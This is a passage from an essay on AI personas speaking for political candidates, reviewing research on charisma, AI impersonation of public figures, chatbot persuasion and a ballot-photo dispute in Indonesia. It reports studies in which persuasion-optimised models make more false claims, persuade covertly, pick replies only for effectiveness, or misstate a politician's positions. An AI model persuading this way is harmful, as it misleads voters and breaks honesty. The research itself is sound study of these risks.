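The researchers also showed the two speeches to 301 people online. These viewers rated Mike as clearly more charismatic in the charismatic version, but they didn't find the job more meaningful or report different emotions. The workers themselves may have reacted differently. Still, if a speech can change how hard people work without changing anything they can report about the work, listeners will find it hard to correct for its influence, which is the worry behind Susser and colleagues' account of manipulation.

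### Watching alone and watching together

Antonakis and colleagues then tried to reproduce the effect in the laboratory with a standard cooperation game. Four players each receive 20 points a round for ten rounds and decide how many to put into a common pool. Each point in the pool pays 0.4 points to every player, so the group receives 1.6 points in total but the contributor gets back only 0.4. Before playing, participants watched a video of an actor urging them to contribute.

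| How participants watched | Participants | Average contribution after standard speech | Average contribution after charismatic speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 436, including some who saw no speech | 10.1 | 11.2 |
| Alone, with contributions also sending money to a children's hospital | 300 | 13.6 | 13.9 |
| Together in front of a television, with the same donations | 228 | 13.6 | 16.1 |

Only the last difference is statistically significant. It was small in the first round and grew later, mainly because groups that had seen the charismatic speech together gave up on cooperation more slowly. The researchers suspect that charisma builds a shared identity, which requires an audience. But the evidence that watching together made the difference is borderline, with a p-value of about 0.10 in a direct comparison of the two hospital experiments.

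A voter who watches a campaign video alone on a phone is more like the participants in the first two experiments, where charisma made little difference. Other research on remote audiences is mixed. *Effects of charismatic leadership and rewards on individual performance* (Meslec, Curseu and colleagues, 2020) repeated the envelope study's design with video instead of a live speaker. In a first sample of 118 people, charisma had no effect, though rewards still did. A second study used 274 people and a charity closer to the participants' own community, and Antonakis and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that charisma on video can increase effort. According to Schuller and colleagues, a 2022 meta-analysis by Ernst and others found an average effect on performance of 0.52 standard deviations in person (four studies) and 0.01 in virtual settings (six studies).

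Writing may weaken charisma further. In a separate study, Antonakis and colleagues added the tactics to written messages that players sent each other, and contributions didn't change. But they also cite an experiment in which a short charismatic text got more effort out of online workers, so a text chatbot might still be charismatic. I expect a persona to have the most effect on a big screen at a rally, where the candidate could usually have appeared in person.

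### How voters respond to looks and manner

None of these experiments involved voting. The same group's closest evidence on elections is a study of US presidential candidates' nomination speeches from 1916 to 2008. According to Antonakis and colleagues, the verbal tactics in those speeches helped predict who won, even after accounting for the state of the economy. But the study covers only about two dozen elections, and a candidate who is already winning may find it easier to sound confident.

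Candidates' looks also predict election results. In *Inferences of Competence from Faces Predict Election Outcomes* (2005), Alexander Todorov and colleagues showed people photographs of rival candidates for the US Congress and asked which one looked more competent. The candidate they chose won in about 70 percent of Senate races, and people did better than chance after only a one-second look. Antonakis and a co-author later showed children aged five to thirteen pairs of French candidates and asked them to choose a captain. The children also tended to pick the winners.

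These findings don't prove that faces win elections, because a party with a good chance of taking a seat can attract a more impressive candidate. *Candidate Faces and Election Outcomes* (Atkinson, Enos and Hill, 2009) found that parties tend to run challengers with more competent-looking faces in closer races. It still estimated that a challenger's face changed some votes, but not enough to decide any of the 99 Senate elections it examined.

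Voices are easier to study experimentally because researchers can change the pitch of a recording and leave everything else alone. For *Sounds Like a Winner* (2012), Klofstad, Anderson and Peters recorded men and women asking for votes and made a higher and a lower version of each recording. Listeners tended to vote for the lower voice, whether the speaker was a man or a woman. Anyone who clones a voice can lower its pitch in the same way, and few listeners would know.

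But a better performance may change fewer political opinions than campaigns hope. *The (Minimal) Persuasive Advantage of Political Video over Text* (Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues, 2021) tested political messages on 7,609 Americans, using short videos, detailed transcripts and a control group. Video made people more likely to believe that the events shown had happened, but it was only slightly better than text at changing their attitudes or what they intended to do. Because the transcripts had no face or voice, that slight advantage is a rough upper limit on what most campaigns can gain on policy questions by improving a speaker's face or voice.

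The study didn't test whether voters liked the speaker more, which is the effect the halting candidate's campaign wants. Its result on belief is more worrying for personas. If video is especially good at convincing people that something happened, it should also be good at convincing them that the candidate talks the way the persona does.

Charisma also seems to work best on people who already agree with the speaker. A researcher in the *Ask the Expert* section of *Spiegeloog*, an Amsterdam psychology magazine, cites a 2025 study by Wilms and others that found some evidence that charismatic tactics have the most effect when speaker and listener share values. A more charismatic persona may therefore be better at getting supporters to turn out than at winning over opponents.

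### Avatars that differ for each viewer

A live speaker can look only one listener in the eye at a time. In the early 2000s Jeremy Bailenson and colleagues pointed out that an avatar doesn't have this limit, because a computer draws the scene separately for each person. They used the term transformed social interaction for software changing how people appear to each other while they talk. In *Transformed Social Interaction, Augmented Gaze, and Social Influence in Immersive Virtual Environments* (2005), a presenter in virtual reality read a persuasive passage to two listeners. In one condition, the software showed each listener the presenter's avatar looking directly and only at them. Women agreed with the passage more in this condition than when the gaze was normal or reduced, but men did not.

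Bailenson, Iyengar and colleagues applied the idea to politics in *Facial Similarity between Voters and Candidates Causes Influence* (2008), blending photographs of candidates with photographs of the participants. In the week of the 2006 election for governor of Florida, people in a national sample preferred the candidate whose face was blended with their own, and they didn't notice the blending. In a test with George W. Bush and John Kerry a week before the 2004 presidential election, the blending influenced independents and weak partisans but not strong partisans. In a third experiment, party and policy mattered far more than the blending, which mainly helped unfamiliar candidates.

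This is probably the best evidence that a persona can gain support in a way that no human speaker could. It also shows a gap in the parity rule. A blended face needn't be more charismatic than the original, since it doesn't appeal to values, symbols or emotions, and an outside judge who saw only one version might find nothing wrong with it. But it exploits a resemblance that software has manufactured for one voter, and every account of manipulation in the previous section gives grounds for objecting to that.

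The same thing may be possible with voices. *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design* (2026) cites earlier work in which people liked robots more when the robots' synthetic voices were designed to resemble their own, even if they weren't aware of the resemblance. In *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation*, Rosenberg (2026) expects advertisers to use virtual salespeople whose looks and conversation adapt to each customer, and describes a short film in which a husband, wife and son in a restaurant each see a different waiter. This is a prediction, not an experimental result, but generating a separate face for each viewer no longer requires a laboratory.

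### Machines tuned for charisma

Researchers have only begun to test whether the charismatic tactics work as well when a machine uses them. The closest results are about voice. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) reports a 2025 study by Voorveld and others in which synthetic speech that responded to what the user had said was more persuasive than the same content as text. It also reviews evidence that synthetic speech gives people a stronger sense of dealing with a person than text does, even when they know it is artificial. Wittenberg and colleagues found little advantage for video, but their clips couldn't respond to viewers, so both results may be right.

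Cloning a known person's voice is a limited way to convey their personality. *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design* tested whether invented characters given familiar people's voices also took on their personalities. Listeners' judgements often depended more on how artificial the result seemed or how badly the voice suited the character's appearance. A candidate's persona avoids the second problem because its face and voice belong together. It may still sound artificial, though better software will presumably reduce that.

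Software can also measure charisma, which matters because the parity rule lacks a way to measure it. *Harnessing Large Language Models* (2024) describes a model that detects the charismatic tactics in text with 98.96 percent accuracy. That figure may overstate how well the model works, because most sentences contain no metaphor, and a detector that never found one would usually be right. Agreement between people can be misleading for the same reason. Two trained coders agreed on 97 percent of their decisions about Mike's standard speech, but their agreement was only 0.63 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A regulator could probably use a tool like this to show that a persona's script has three times as many tactics as the candidate's usual speeches. The tool couldn't judge the quality of the metaphors, and it would miss the voice and face altogether.

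### Does charisma indicate competence?

Charisma is a real ability in at least one respect, since workers who heard the more charismatic speech did more for the same money. A mayor who could get the same extra effort from volunteers after a flood would be a better mayor for it. But Mike was an actor with a script, so his speech gave workers no good reason to think he could run a hospital charity.

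The MBA students are harder to interpret. They seemed more competent after the course, though their plans were the same. Antonakis could say that learning the tactics is itself informative, because a lazy or dull person might not have managed the 80 to 90 hours the students put in, or the 30 or so the Swiss managers did. That fits the idea of charisma as a costly signal, but the signal seems to be mainly evidence that somebody practised or could afford a course.

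Other evidence is less favourable to charisma. Klofstad and Anderson, in *Voice Pitch Predicts Electability, but Does Not Signal Leadership Ability* (2018), found that people preferred politicians with lower voices, though those politicians were no better at leading. Schuller and colleagues also cite a 2021 study in which people with more psychopathic traits scored higher on charismatic leadership.

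Charisma could also make competence harder to judge by other means. The researcher in Spiegeloog reports an experiment in which people remembered fewer facts from a speech about climate change when the speaker was more charismatic. This is odd, because metaphors and stories are supposed to make a message easier to remember. Perhaps listeners remember the metaphors and stories but forget the figures. If the finding holds up, a campaign that makes its candidate's persona more charismatic could leave voters knowing less about the candidate's plans, even if every figure in the script is correct.

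On balance, a candidate's charisma is some evidence of how well they can move a crowd but, as far as anyone has shown, not much evidence of whether they will make good decisions. A persona more charismatic than the candidate therefore misleads voters most when the job involves rallying people, as a president's does, and much less when the job is county treasurer.

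## AI answers judged more authentic than the politicians' own

The plain and charismatic speeches in those experiments carried much the same message. When a language model writes a persona's answers, the message can change too, and listeners may still believe it came from the person the persona represents.

Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models can impersonate politicians and other public figures*, tested this with *Question Time*, a BBC programme in which a panel answers questions from the audience. They took 520 answers that 112 panellists had given in 2020 and 2021. Half of the panellists were politicians, and most of the others were business people, journalists, medical experts or writers. The researchers then told OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo to answer the same questions in about 200 words, mimicking the person who had answered on the programme. They gave it only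 the opening paragraph of that person's Wikipedia article as background, though it had probably come across many of the panellists in its training data.

In June 2024, a representative sample of 948 British adults read and rated the answers. They thought every answer was real until the researchers told them about the AI at the end.

### Alone, side by side and under the wrong name

Each participant took one of three tracks. In the first, people saw a question, a panellist's name and one answer, either the real one or the AI's. They rated how likely it was that the panellist had really said this (authenticity), how logically the answer flowed (coherence) and how well it addressed the question (relevance). In the second, they compared the two answers side by side on the same three points. In the third, they rated only authenticity and were given a short biography of the speaker, but some unknowingly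 read a real answer under the wrong person's name.

The AI's answers came out ahead every time:

| How participants saw the answers | Authenticity | Coherence | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 0.66 | 1.25 | 1.23 |
| Side by side | 0.22 | 1.04 | 0.84 |
| One at a time, with a biography | 0.28 | Not rated | Not rated |

These numbers are standardised effects, meaning the gap between two average ratings divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the ratings vary. In the first track, real answers averaged 0.47 for authenticity and AI answers averaged 0.95 on a scale from −2 to +2, so both seemed fairly authentic. An effect of 0.66 means that a randomly chosen AI answer would be rated higher than a randomly chosen real one roughly 68 percent of the time. For coherence and relevance, the AI answer would be rated higher about 81 percent of the time.

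The authenticity gap shrank when people could compare the answers directly. They judged the AI's answer more authentic in 47 percent of comparisons and the politician's in 33 percent, and saw no difference in the rest. 404 Media reported that more than half of the participants found the chatbot more authentic, which is true only if ties are excluded.

The third track included wrong names to check whether people would accept any answer as authentic. Participants rated real answers clearly lower under the wrong name than under the right one (an effect of 0.46), so they did consider who was supposed to be speaking. They also read the same one-paragraph biography that GPT-4 Turbo had worked from. That should have helped the AI, but its lead was smaller than when people saw only a name.

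### Different views under the same name

People in the second track also judged whether the two answers had the same content, and thought it differed in about half of the comparisons and matched in only about a third. The AI's answers did not seem more authentic when the content matched. Herbold and colleagues found a weak negative correlation of −0.16 between similarity and authenticity, which they don't consider notable. The pattern is clearer in their raw counts. When participants thought the answers differed, they found the AI's more authentic in 279 judgments and the real one in 158. When they thought the answers matched, the counts were 119 and 126. Most of the AI's lead therefore came from answers that didn't match what the panellist had said.

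Two answers can differ in content without expressing different opinions. For the journal version of their study, *LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original*, Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2026) read a random 50 of the answer pairs that participants thought were different. In 21 pairs, the panellist and the AI argued differently but did not disagree. In 16, one of them dodged the question. In the other 13, they took different positions. Extrapolated to the whole set, this suggests that about 13 percent of the AI's answers would contradict the panellist's, but the sample is small and the true share could easily be 8 or 19 percent.

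The dodged questions matter more for a persona than this count suggests. In 14 of those 16 pairs, only the AI addressed the question. Herbold and colleagues don't count these as differences in stance, since one side took none. But a politician who is asked whether taxes will rise may avoid the question on purpose, and a persona that answers it commits its principal to something. (Some of the panellists probably just rambled.)

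One plausible explanation for why an answer with the wrong content could sound more like the person is that people judge authenticity by the little they know about a speaker, such as their party and job. Suppose the halting candidate opposes their own party's plan to close a small maternity unit. A model that works from a short biography will probably defend the closure fluently. Voters who know only the candidate's party will find that answer more typical of the candidate than the candidate's real view. The third track fits this explanation, because participants noticed when an answer came from the wrong sort of person, and the AI's answers usually matched the kind of person the politician was.

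Still, nobody asked the panellists what they thought of the AI's answers. They might have agreed with points they didn't make on the night, so the 13 percent is only an indirect measure of how often the AI misrepresented them.

### Whether more information fixes the problem

A campaign that builds a persona with the candidate's consent can give the model speeches, voting records and policy papers, which seems to help. *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025) had language models predict how individual members would vote. It found that additional information could make the models easier to steer. The models also leaned to the centre-left, both in the votes they predicted and in how well they kept to a member's position when the debate's arguments changed. If that bias persists in newer models, a conservative's persona will need more checking than a social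 democrat's.

Other AI copies of real people have also gone wrong in consistent ways. *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025) compared politically active users of X with AI agents that replied to the same posts, and found that the agents could exaggerate the users' traits even when given more data about the users. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) tested AI copies of survey participants. In one of its studies, participants picked the correct definitions of various fees 52 percent of the time, compared with almost 100 percent for their copies. The copies also supported regulating fees more than the participants did, and political ideology had a stronger effect on their answers. A voter who met such a copy would think the person was better informed and more partisan than they are.

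Knowing a lot about someone does not guarantee a good copy. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) summarises research on copies that drew on more than 500 answers from each participant. Across 164 measures, the copies' responses correlated only 0.20 with the participants' own, where 1 would be a perfect match. That was only modestly better than a model with no information about the individual.

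### How far to trust the ratings

The panellists were speaking live on national television, while GPT-4 Turbo produced finished text. Steffen Herbold, who led the research, told 404 Media that the setting was "a bit unfair" and that the team had expected the AI to be more coherent. The surprise was that the AI's answers were also judged more authentic, though the format may partly explain this too, since a transcript keeps a speaker's tangled sentences but loses the tone of voice that made them clear. A fairer test would compare the AI's answers with written statements from the panellists' press offices.

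Most participants also knew little about the people they were judging. In each group of the third track, only 48 to 62 of the 520 answers had a rater who was at least somewhat familiar with the speaker. Among these, the AI's lead was no longer statistically significant, although the ratings looked much the same. Participants often disagreed, too. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of agreement that reaches 1 when raters agree perfectly, ranged from 0.20 to 0.55, and researchers usually want at least 0.7. The disagreement has little effect on an average over hundreds of answers, but it makes the link between content and authenticity hard to measure.

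GPT-4 Turbo is now several generations old, and the 2026 article uses the same survey as the 2024 version. Newer models write better, so they would probably lead by at least as much in coherence. It is less clear that they would represent the panellists more accurately, because a Wikipedia paragraph leaves out most of what a person thinks.

The experiment also didn't measure charisma. The AI's answers used more varied vocabulary and more abstract nouns, repeated more words from the question and rarely included phrases like "I think". This sounds more like a well-briefed official than a great orator. The participants didn't seem to notice or mind the style, though software could tell the two kinds of answer apart 89 percent of the time. A parity rule that counted charismatic tactics might therefore miss most of what made the AI's answers better than the panellists'.

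In an earlier study, *Digital Avatars*, Rupprecht, Chang and colleagues (2024) built avatars of Donald Trump and Joe Biden and gave them 17 questions from the first presidential debate of 2020. These avatars also beat the real candidates on both authenticity and favourability, but the judges were instances of GPT-3.5, another OpenAI model, playing assigned roles such as an American voter, a far-left or far-right judge, or a close member of the candidate's family. The study shows that one language model rated another's text above a debate transcript, which is no reason to think that Americans would prefer the avatars.

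### Judges who know the person

People who know someone well are harder to fool, at least when the copies are simple. In *Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a volunteer contributed ten years of private messages, and the researchers built several AI copies of the volunteer with a small open model. Participants then ranked the copies' replies alongside the volunteer's own. Five strangers, who had only a basic profile, ranked one copy's replies significantly above the real ones. Seven people who had been friends with the volunteer for at least three years ranked the real replies first and found that same copy among the least convincing.

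Training a model on the volunteer's messages captured their writing style, while letting it look up old messages better captured their opinions and preferences. A campaign could therefore reproduce a candidate's phrasing but get the policies wrong. Combining the two methods worked best.

Wellyanto and colleagues made the test harder by letting people talk to the copy. One of the researchers supplied ten years of messages, and 20 friends and colleagues each chatted with the researcher and an AI copy at the same time. They identified the real person in 13 of 20 rounds. In another version, the copy competed against friends who were also imitating the researcher, and it won 7 of 10 rounds. Neither result differs significantly from chance. The friends and colleagues may have been modestly better than chance at identifying the real person, but there were too few rounds to confirm it.

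Most voters are in the same position as the strangers in Guo's study. They have a rough profile of the candidate and no old messages to compare the answers with.

### Voices and faces

The *Question Time* participants never heard a voice. Cloned voices can pass for the real person, but they don't seem more real than the original. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025), listeners judged a clone and a recording of the real speaker to be the same person about 80 percent of the time, and correctly identified a voice as AI-generated only about 60 percent of the time. Earlier research found that people judge AI-generated faces more human than photographs of real people. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) looked for the same effect with voices and didn't find it.

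The evidence on video is older or thinner. WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* describes experiments from 2020 in which some people saw a deepfake of Elizabeth Warren in an invented scandal. The video deceived 42 percent of them, no more than other formats of the same story did. Students at Utah Valley University made real and synthetic videos for and against a fictional ballot measure. KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media* reports no significant difference in how much the two kinds changed viewers' opinions.

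These results suggest that a persona's advantage comes mainly from its words, while the cloned voice and face make people believe the words are the candidate's. An experiment could test this by presenting the same answers as text, in the panellist's own voice and in a cloned voice.

### What the participants wanted

Before they learned about the AI, more than 85 percent of Herbold's participants agreed that anyone who uses AI in public debates should say so and should disclose how the system was developed. Only 7 of the 948 changed their minds about the first requirement after they found out. Participants were much more divided about regulation, with similar numbers in favour, opposed and undecided. Afterwards, 64 people became more favourable to regulation and 22 less so.

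Of the 248 respondents who left comments, 39 worried about deception and 36 thought the answers showed AI could be useful in debates. Only 7 said they had suspected AI during the survey, and their reason was that the answers were so coherent.

The experiment can't show whether an identity label would have changed the ratings. But even with a label on every AI answer, readers couldn't have told which answers contradicted the panellists and which agreed with them.

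## AI against expert human persuaders

People can find an answer coherent and authentic without changing their minds. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI changes people's minds more than skilled humans do in typed conversations. Their four preregistered experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

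In the first three experiments, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a statement about British policy. Software then matched them with a human or AI persuader without telling them which. They exchanged messages for a median of 14 minutes and rated the statement again. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political, and the researchers counted only the shift beyond the control group's. The AI persuaders were models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, instructed to argue from facts and evidence.

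### The human opponents

The least prepared opponents were 132 random members of Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies. To find better persuaders, the researchers held a four-round tournament in which 1,154 Prolific members competed to persuade strangers, and 87 of the top performers went on to face the AI. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the policy statements, did about eight hours of paid research and earned bonuses based on how they did relative to the AI. The last group was 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

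| Human persuaders | Number | Points by which they shifted opinion | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The AI shifted opinion by about 13 points. This figure pools three experiments. In the first, where the debaters competed, they were 6.0 points behind the AI. When the researchers estimated a separate effect for each layperson and debater, even the best was four points short of the AI. Among participants who had opposed a statement, 48 percent of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 percent in the groups that talked to humans.

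The researchers then invited the debaters back for coaching, and 43 returned. Over two four-hour sessions, they could chat with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and see how much each of their conversations had shifted the other person's view. The coaching tool also showed what the AI would have written at any point in their old transcripts. Afterwards the debaters made 54 percent more checkable claims per conversation, but they were only 1.0 point more persuasive, a gain that could easily be due to chance. The AI still led them by 4.1 points.

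Coached candidates at least keep the skill. But champion debaters still couldn't match the opponent that beat them after spending eight hours with it, so a candidate for county treasurer is unlikely to catch up with a chatbot that speaks in their name.

### Information rather than charm

The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and spent about a minute and a half on each, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. In the second experiment, the researchers made some AI persuaders write as briefly and slowly as the debaters. With those limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, give or take about 1.7.

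Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's advantage to the number of factual claims it makes. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in how far opinion moved. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no clear difference between AI and human persuaders.

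Charm explains less of the AI's persuasiveness than the content of its arguments does. Participants who talked to the restricted AI rated both the strength of its arguments and how much they had learned about 12 points lower on a 100-point scale. They also felt less understood and enjoyed the conversation less, but only by 6 or 7 points. Human persuaders who said they relied on stories, values or attentive listening did no better than those who relied on facts. The AI used fewer emphatic words than the humans.

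The restriction changed length, speed and the number of claims all at once, and a slow, terse partner may be less persuasive for reasons other than making fewer claims. The researchers also can't say why more claims persuade more. Each one might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the argument a particular person cares about. People might also take a long list as a sign of a strong case, without weighing what is on it. Sunstein objects to influence that bypasses reflection, so he would have reason to worry about that last possibility but not much about the other two.

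On any of these explanations, a limit on charisma would not remove the AI's advantage. A chatbot that spoke for the halting candidate could avoid metaphors and anecdotes, match the candidate's flat manner and still be much more persuasive than the candidate. A regulator could copy the experiment and require a persona to write no faster or longer than its principal. But voters would then get about a third as many facts, and whether that is a loss depends on whether the facts are true.

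### Accuracy

An earlier study suggests that many of them won't be. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 models argue about 707 political issues in more than 91,000 conversations with British adults. Of the eight strategies they tried, telling the model to provide information worked best. It moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Reframing arguments in terms of the listener's moral values did worse than the plain instruction, although appeals to values are central to charisma as Antonakis defines it. Tailoring the arguments to the person added less than a point.

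About four-fifths of the models' claims were accurate, but accuracy tended to fall as persuasion rose. With one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, 62 percent of claims were accurate when the researchers told it to use information, and 78 percent when they gave it other instructions. They estimated that a model with every setting chosen for persuasion would move opinion by 15.9 points and that about 30 percent of its claims would be inaccurate, nearly twice the average.

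The false claims don't seem to make the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it was no more persuasive than before. Models probably make false claims because they are pressed to keep producing evidence and run out of true evidence. People are poor at noticing, though. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relationship between how many of a persuader's claims were false and whether participants thought their partner had lied.

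In the 2025 study, the researchers also trained a second model to predict which of at least a dozen possible replies would change someone's mind the most, and sent that reply. This made the open models 2.3 points more persuasive and lowered their share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. Klenk's theory of manipulation would count this process as manipulative even when the chosen reply was true, because the system picked replies only for their effectiveness.

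Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, takes a more forgiving view. Simon defines persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation as deceiving them. By that standard, an AI that argues from facts is persuading. But hardly anyone can inspect 37 claims in 15 minutes, so whether the AI is persuading or manipulating depends heavily on whether the campaign has checked the claims first.

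A duty of fidelity would also require checking them. If the halting candidate's chatbot held ten thousand conversations at that rate, it would make 370,000 claims in the candidate's name, more than anyone could read. An instruction to be truthful may help. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* that telling models to give only accurate information made them much worse at promoting conspiracy theories. But chatbots in the main experiments on real elections still made false claims despite instructions to stick to the facts.

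### Conversations about candidates

Hause Lin and colleagues published experiments on chatbot persuasion in *Nature* in December 2025. About two months before the 2024 US presidential election, 2,306 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Waldron (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect of traditional advertisements in earlier elections. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. In Canada and Poland the following year, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points.

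The amount of information mattered here too. The chatbots became far less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using facts. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) also reports that they did better when discussing a candidate's policies than the candidate's personality. A campaign trying to win over opponents might therefore gain more from a persona that knows the candidate's hospital plan in detail than from a charming one. However, Harris and Trump are a hard test for personality, because nearly every American already had a view of them. A chatbot might have more success describing the character of an unknown candidate.

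Another reason little-known candidates could gain the most from this technology is that voters usually know very little about races like the one for county treasurer. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* reports that people who knew less about politics were the most persuadable, and that the largest shift in these experiments was among about 500 people who discussed a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics.

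According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them, so Susser and colleagues' account of manipulation as hidden influence gives little reason to object. Under Noggle's account, which focuses on induced mistakes, the false claims are still wrong if the chatbot's makers could have expected them. Chatbots that supported right-leaning candidates made more false claims in all three countries.

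### Persuading people to act

In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether AI could also persuade people to act. They recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Participants talked to a canvasser or to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. When the researchers offered the same people a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

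The AI was told to explain what a donation achieves, so information may have helped here too. In general, though, information seems to matter less for getting people to act than for changing their opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI models asked people to sign real petitions, and in one of the two experiments a conversation raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. Of eight strategies, arguing about the issue with lots of facts was the best for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures, though it still added 16.2 points. A combination of all the strategies added 23.7 points.

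The conversations changed opinions mainly among people who had disagreed, but produced signatures mainly among people who already agreed. Persuading opponents therefore seems to be a different task from getting supporters to act. The case against a charisma limit is strongest for persuading opponents. Charisma may matter more for getting supporters to act, since it seems to work best on people who already agree. But the eight strategies, which included emotional appeals, produced such similar numbers of signatures that charisma probably wouldn't have made a dramatic difference.

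### Outside the paid conversation

All these effects were measured in people who had agreed to a paid conversation, and they mostly faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants from the first three experiments again five to ten months later. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. The AI's remaining effect could still matter in a close race, but campaigns would have to time the conversations well or repeat them.

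Getting people into a persuasive conversation is harder still. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment in which 3,160 registered voters in three US states used a custom-built chatbot for ordinary tasks. After four weeks, the researchers told the chatbot to argue against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. Eight weeks later, these users had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to about 1 percentage point in a hypothetical ballot. Another group moved by 21 points after a single conversation in which the chatbot openly argued against their view.

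The covert chatbot rarely had an opening to raise the subject. It did so in about 3.4 percent of conversations, and four in ten users never saw the subject come up, although the researchers had added economic news and conversation starters to the site to create openings. Users whose habits gave the chatbot more openings were no more persuaded, perhaps because it usually spent only a sentence or two on the subject. Its users were slightly more likely than the control group to say that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it.

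Unlike this chatbot's users, anyone who opens a candidate's persona has chosen to talk about politics, so the conversation will be more like the one that moved people by 21 points. But few people will open it, and they will tend to be supporters or people with firm opinions. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the effects found in studies haven't appeared in the real world at all. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because campaigns rarely run randomised trials and publish the results, and an effect of a point or two is too small to detect in an election result. A persona that phones voters doesn't depend on them opening it, though they can hang up.

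### What a known face might change

The experiments by Hackenburg's team and Lin's team used text, and the participants didn't know the persuader. A familiar candidate could do better or worse. Hackenburg's team notes that messages between people who already know each other can be unusually effective, so an admired candidate's persona might have an advantage over an anonymous chatbot.

Party loyalty is likely to make a candidate's AI persona less persuasive to people outside the candidate's party. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT try to correct Americans' misconceptions about economics. A short warning that ChatGPT was biased against the participant's party made it 28 percent less persuasive, and participants argued back more. Voters would know which side a candidate's persona was on without being warned. It might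 still persuade some opponents, since Lin's chatbots openly took sides and moved opponents more than supporters.

There is now more evidence on persuasion by voice, though a gap remains. Век's *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026), a Russian newspaper report, describes an experiment in which an AI telephoned about 4,300 Americans and tried to change their political views. Male and female voices were about equally persuasive. But a cloned voice can also make listeners believe that a senator is calling, which a generic voice doesn't do.

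The experiments also didn't measure whether talking to a candidate's persona makes people more likely to vote for the candidate, which is what the halting candidate's campaign wants. Hackenburg's participants rated policies, and they rated their partner on things like the strength of the arguments and how enjoyable the conversation was, but the partner wasn't a candidate they could support or reject. Someone could talk to a candidate's persona, keep the same opinion about hospitals and become much readier to vote for the candidate, and neither set of ratings would show that directly. Lin did measure support for a candidate, but those chatbots talked about Harris and Trump and never spoke as them.

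## Retouched candidate portraits in Indonesia

An improved likeness might win a candidate votes without changing anyone's opinion on policy. Indonesia's Constitutional Court (Mahkamah Konstitusi) has considered this possibility twice. In 2019 it rejected a complaint about a flattering ballot photograph, partly because nobody could show that the photograph had affected the vote. In January 2025 it restricted flattering pictures without requiring proof that they affect votes.

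### The photograph on the ballot

In April 2019, Evi Apita Maya won a seat in the Regional Representatives Council, the upper house of Indonesia's parliament. She represented West Nusa Tenggara, a province east of Bali. Candidates for the council run without a party, and the ballot shows their photographs. Farouk Muhammad, a sitting council member who lost to her, challenged the result. According to The Jakarta Post's 2019 report *Court rules in favor of woman accused of photoshopping her way to election win*, he said she had edited her photograph excessively on the ballot and her banners, and that this was dishonest and broke the rules.

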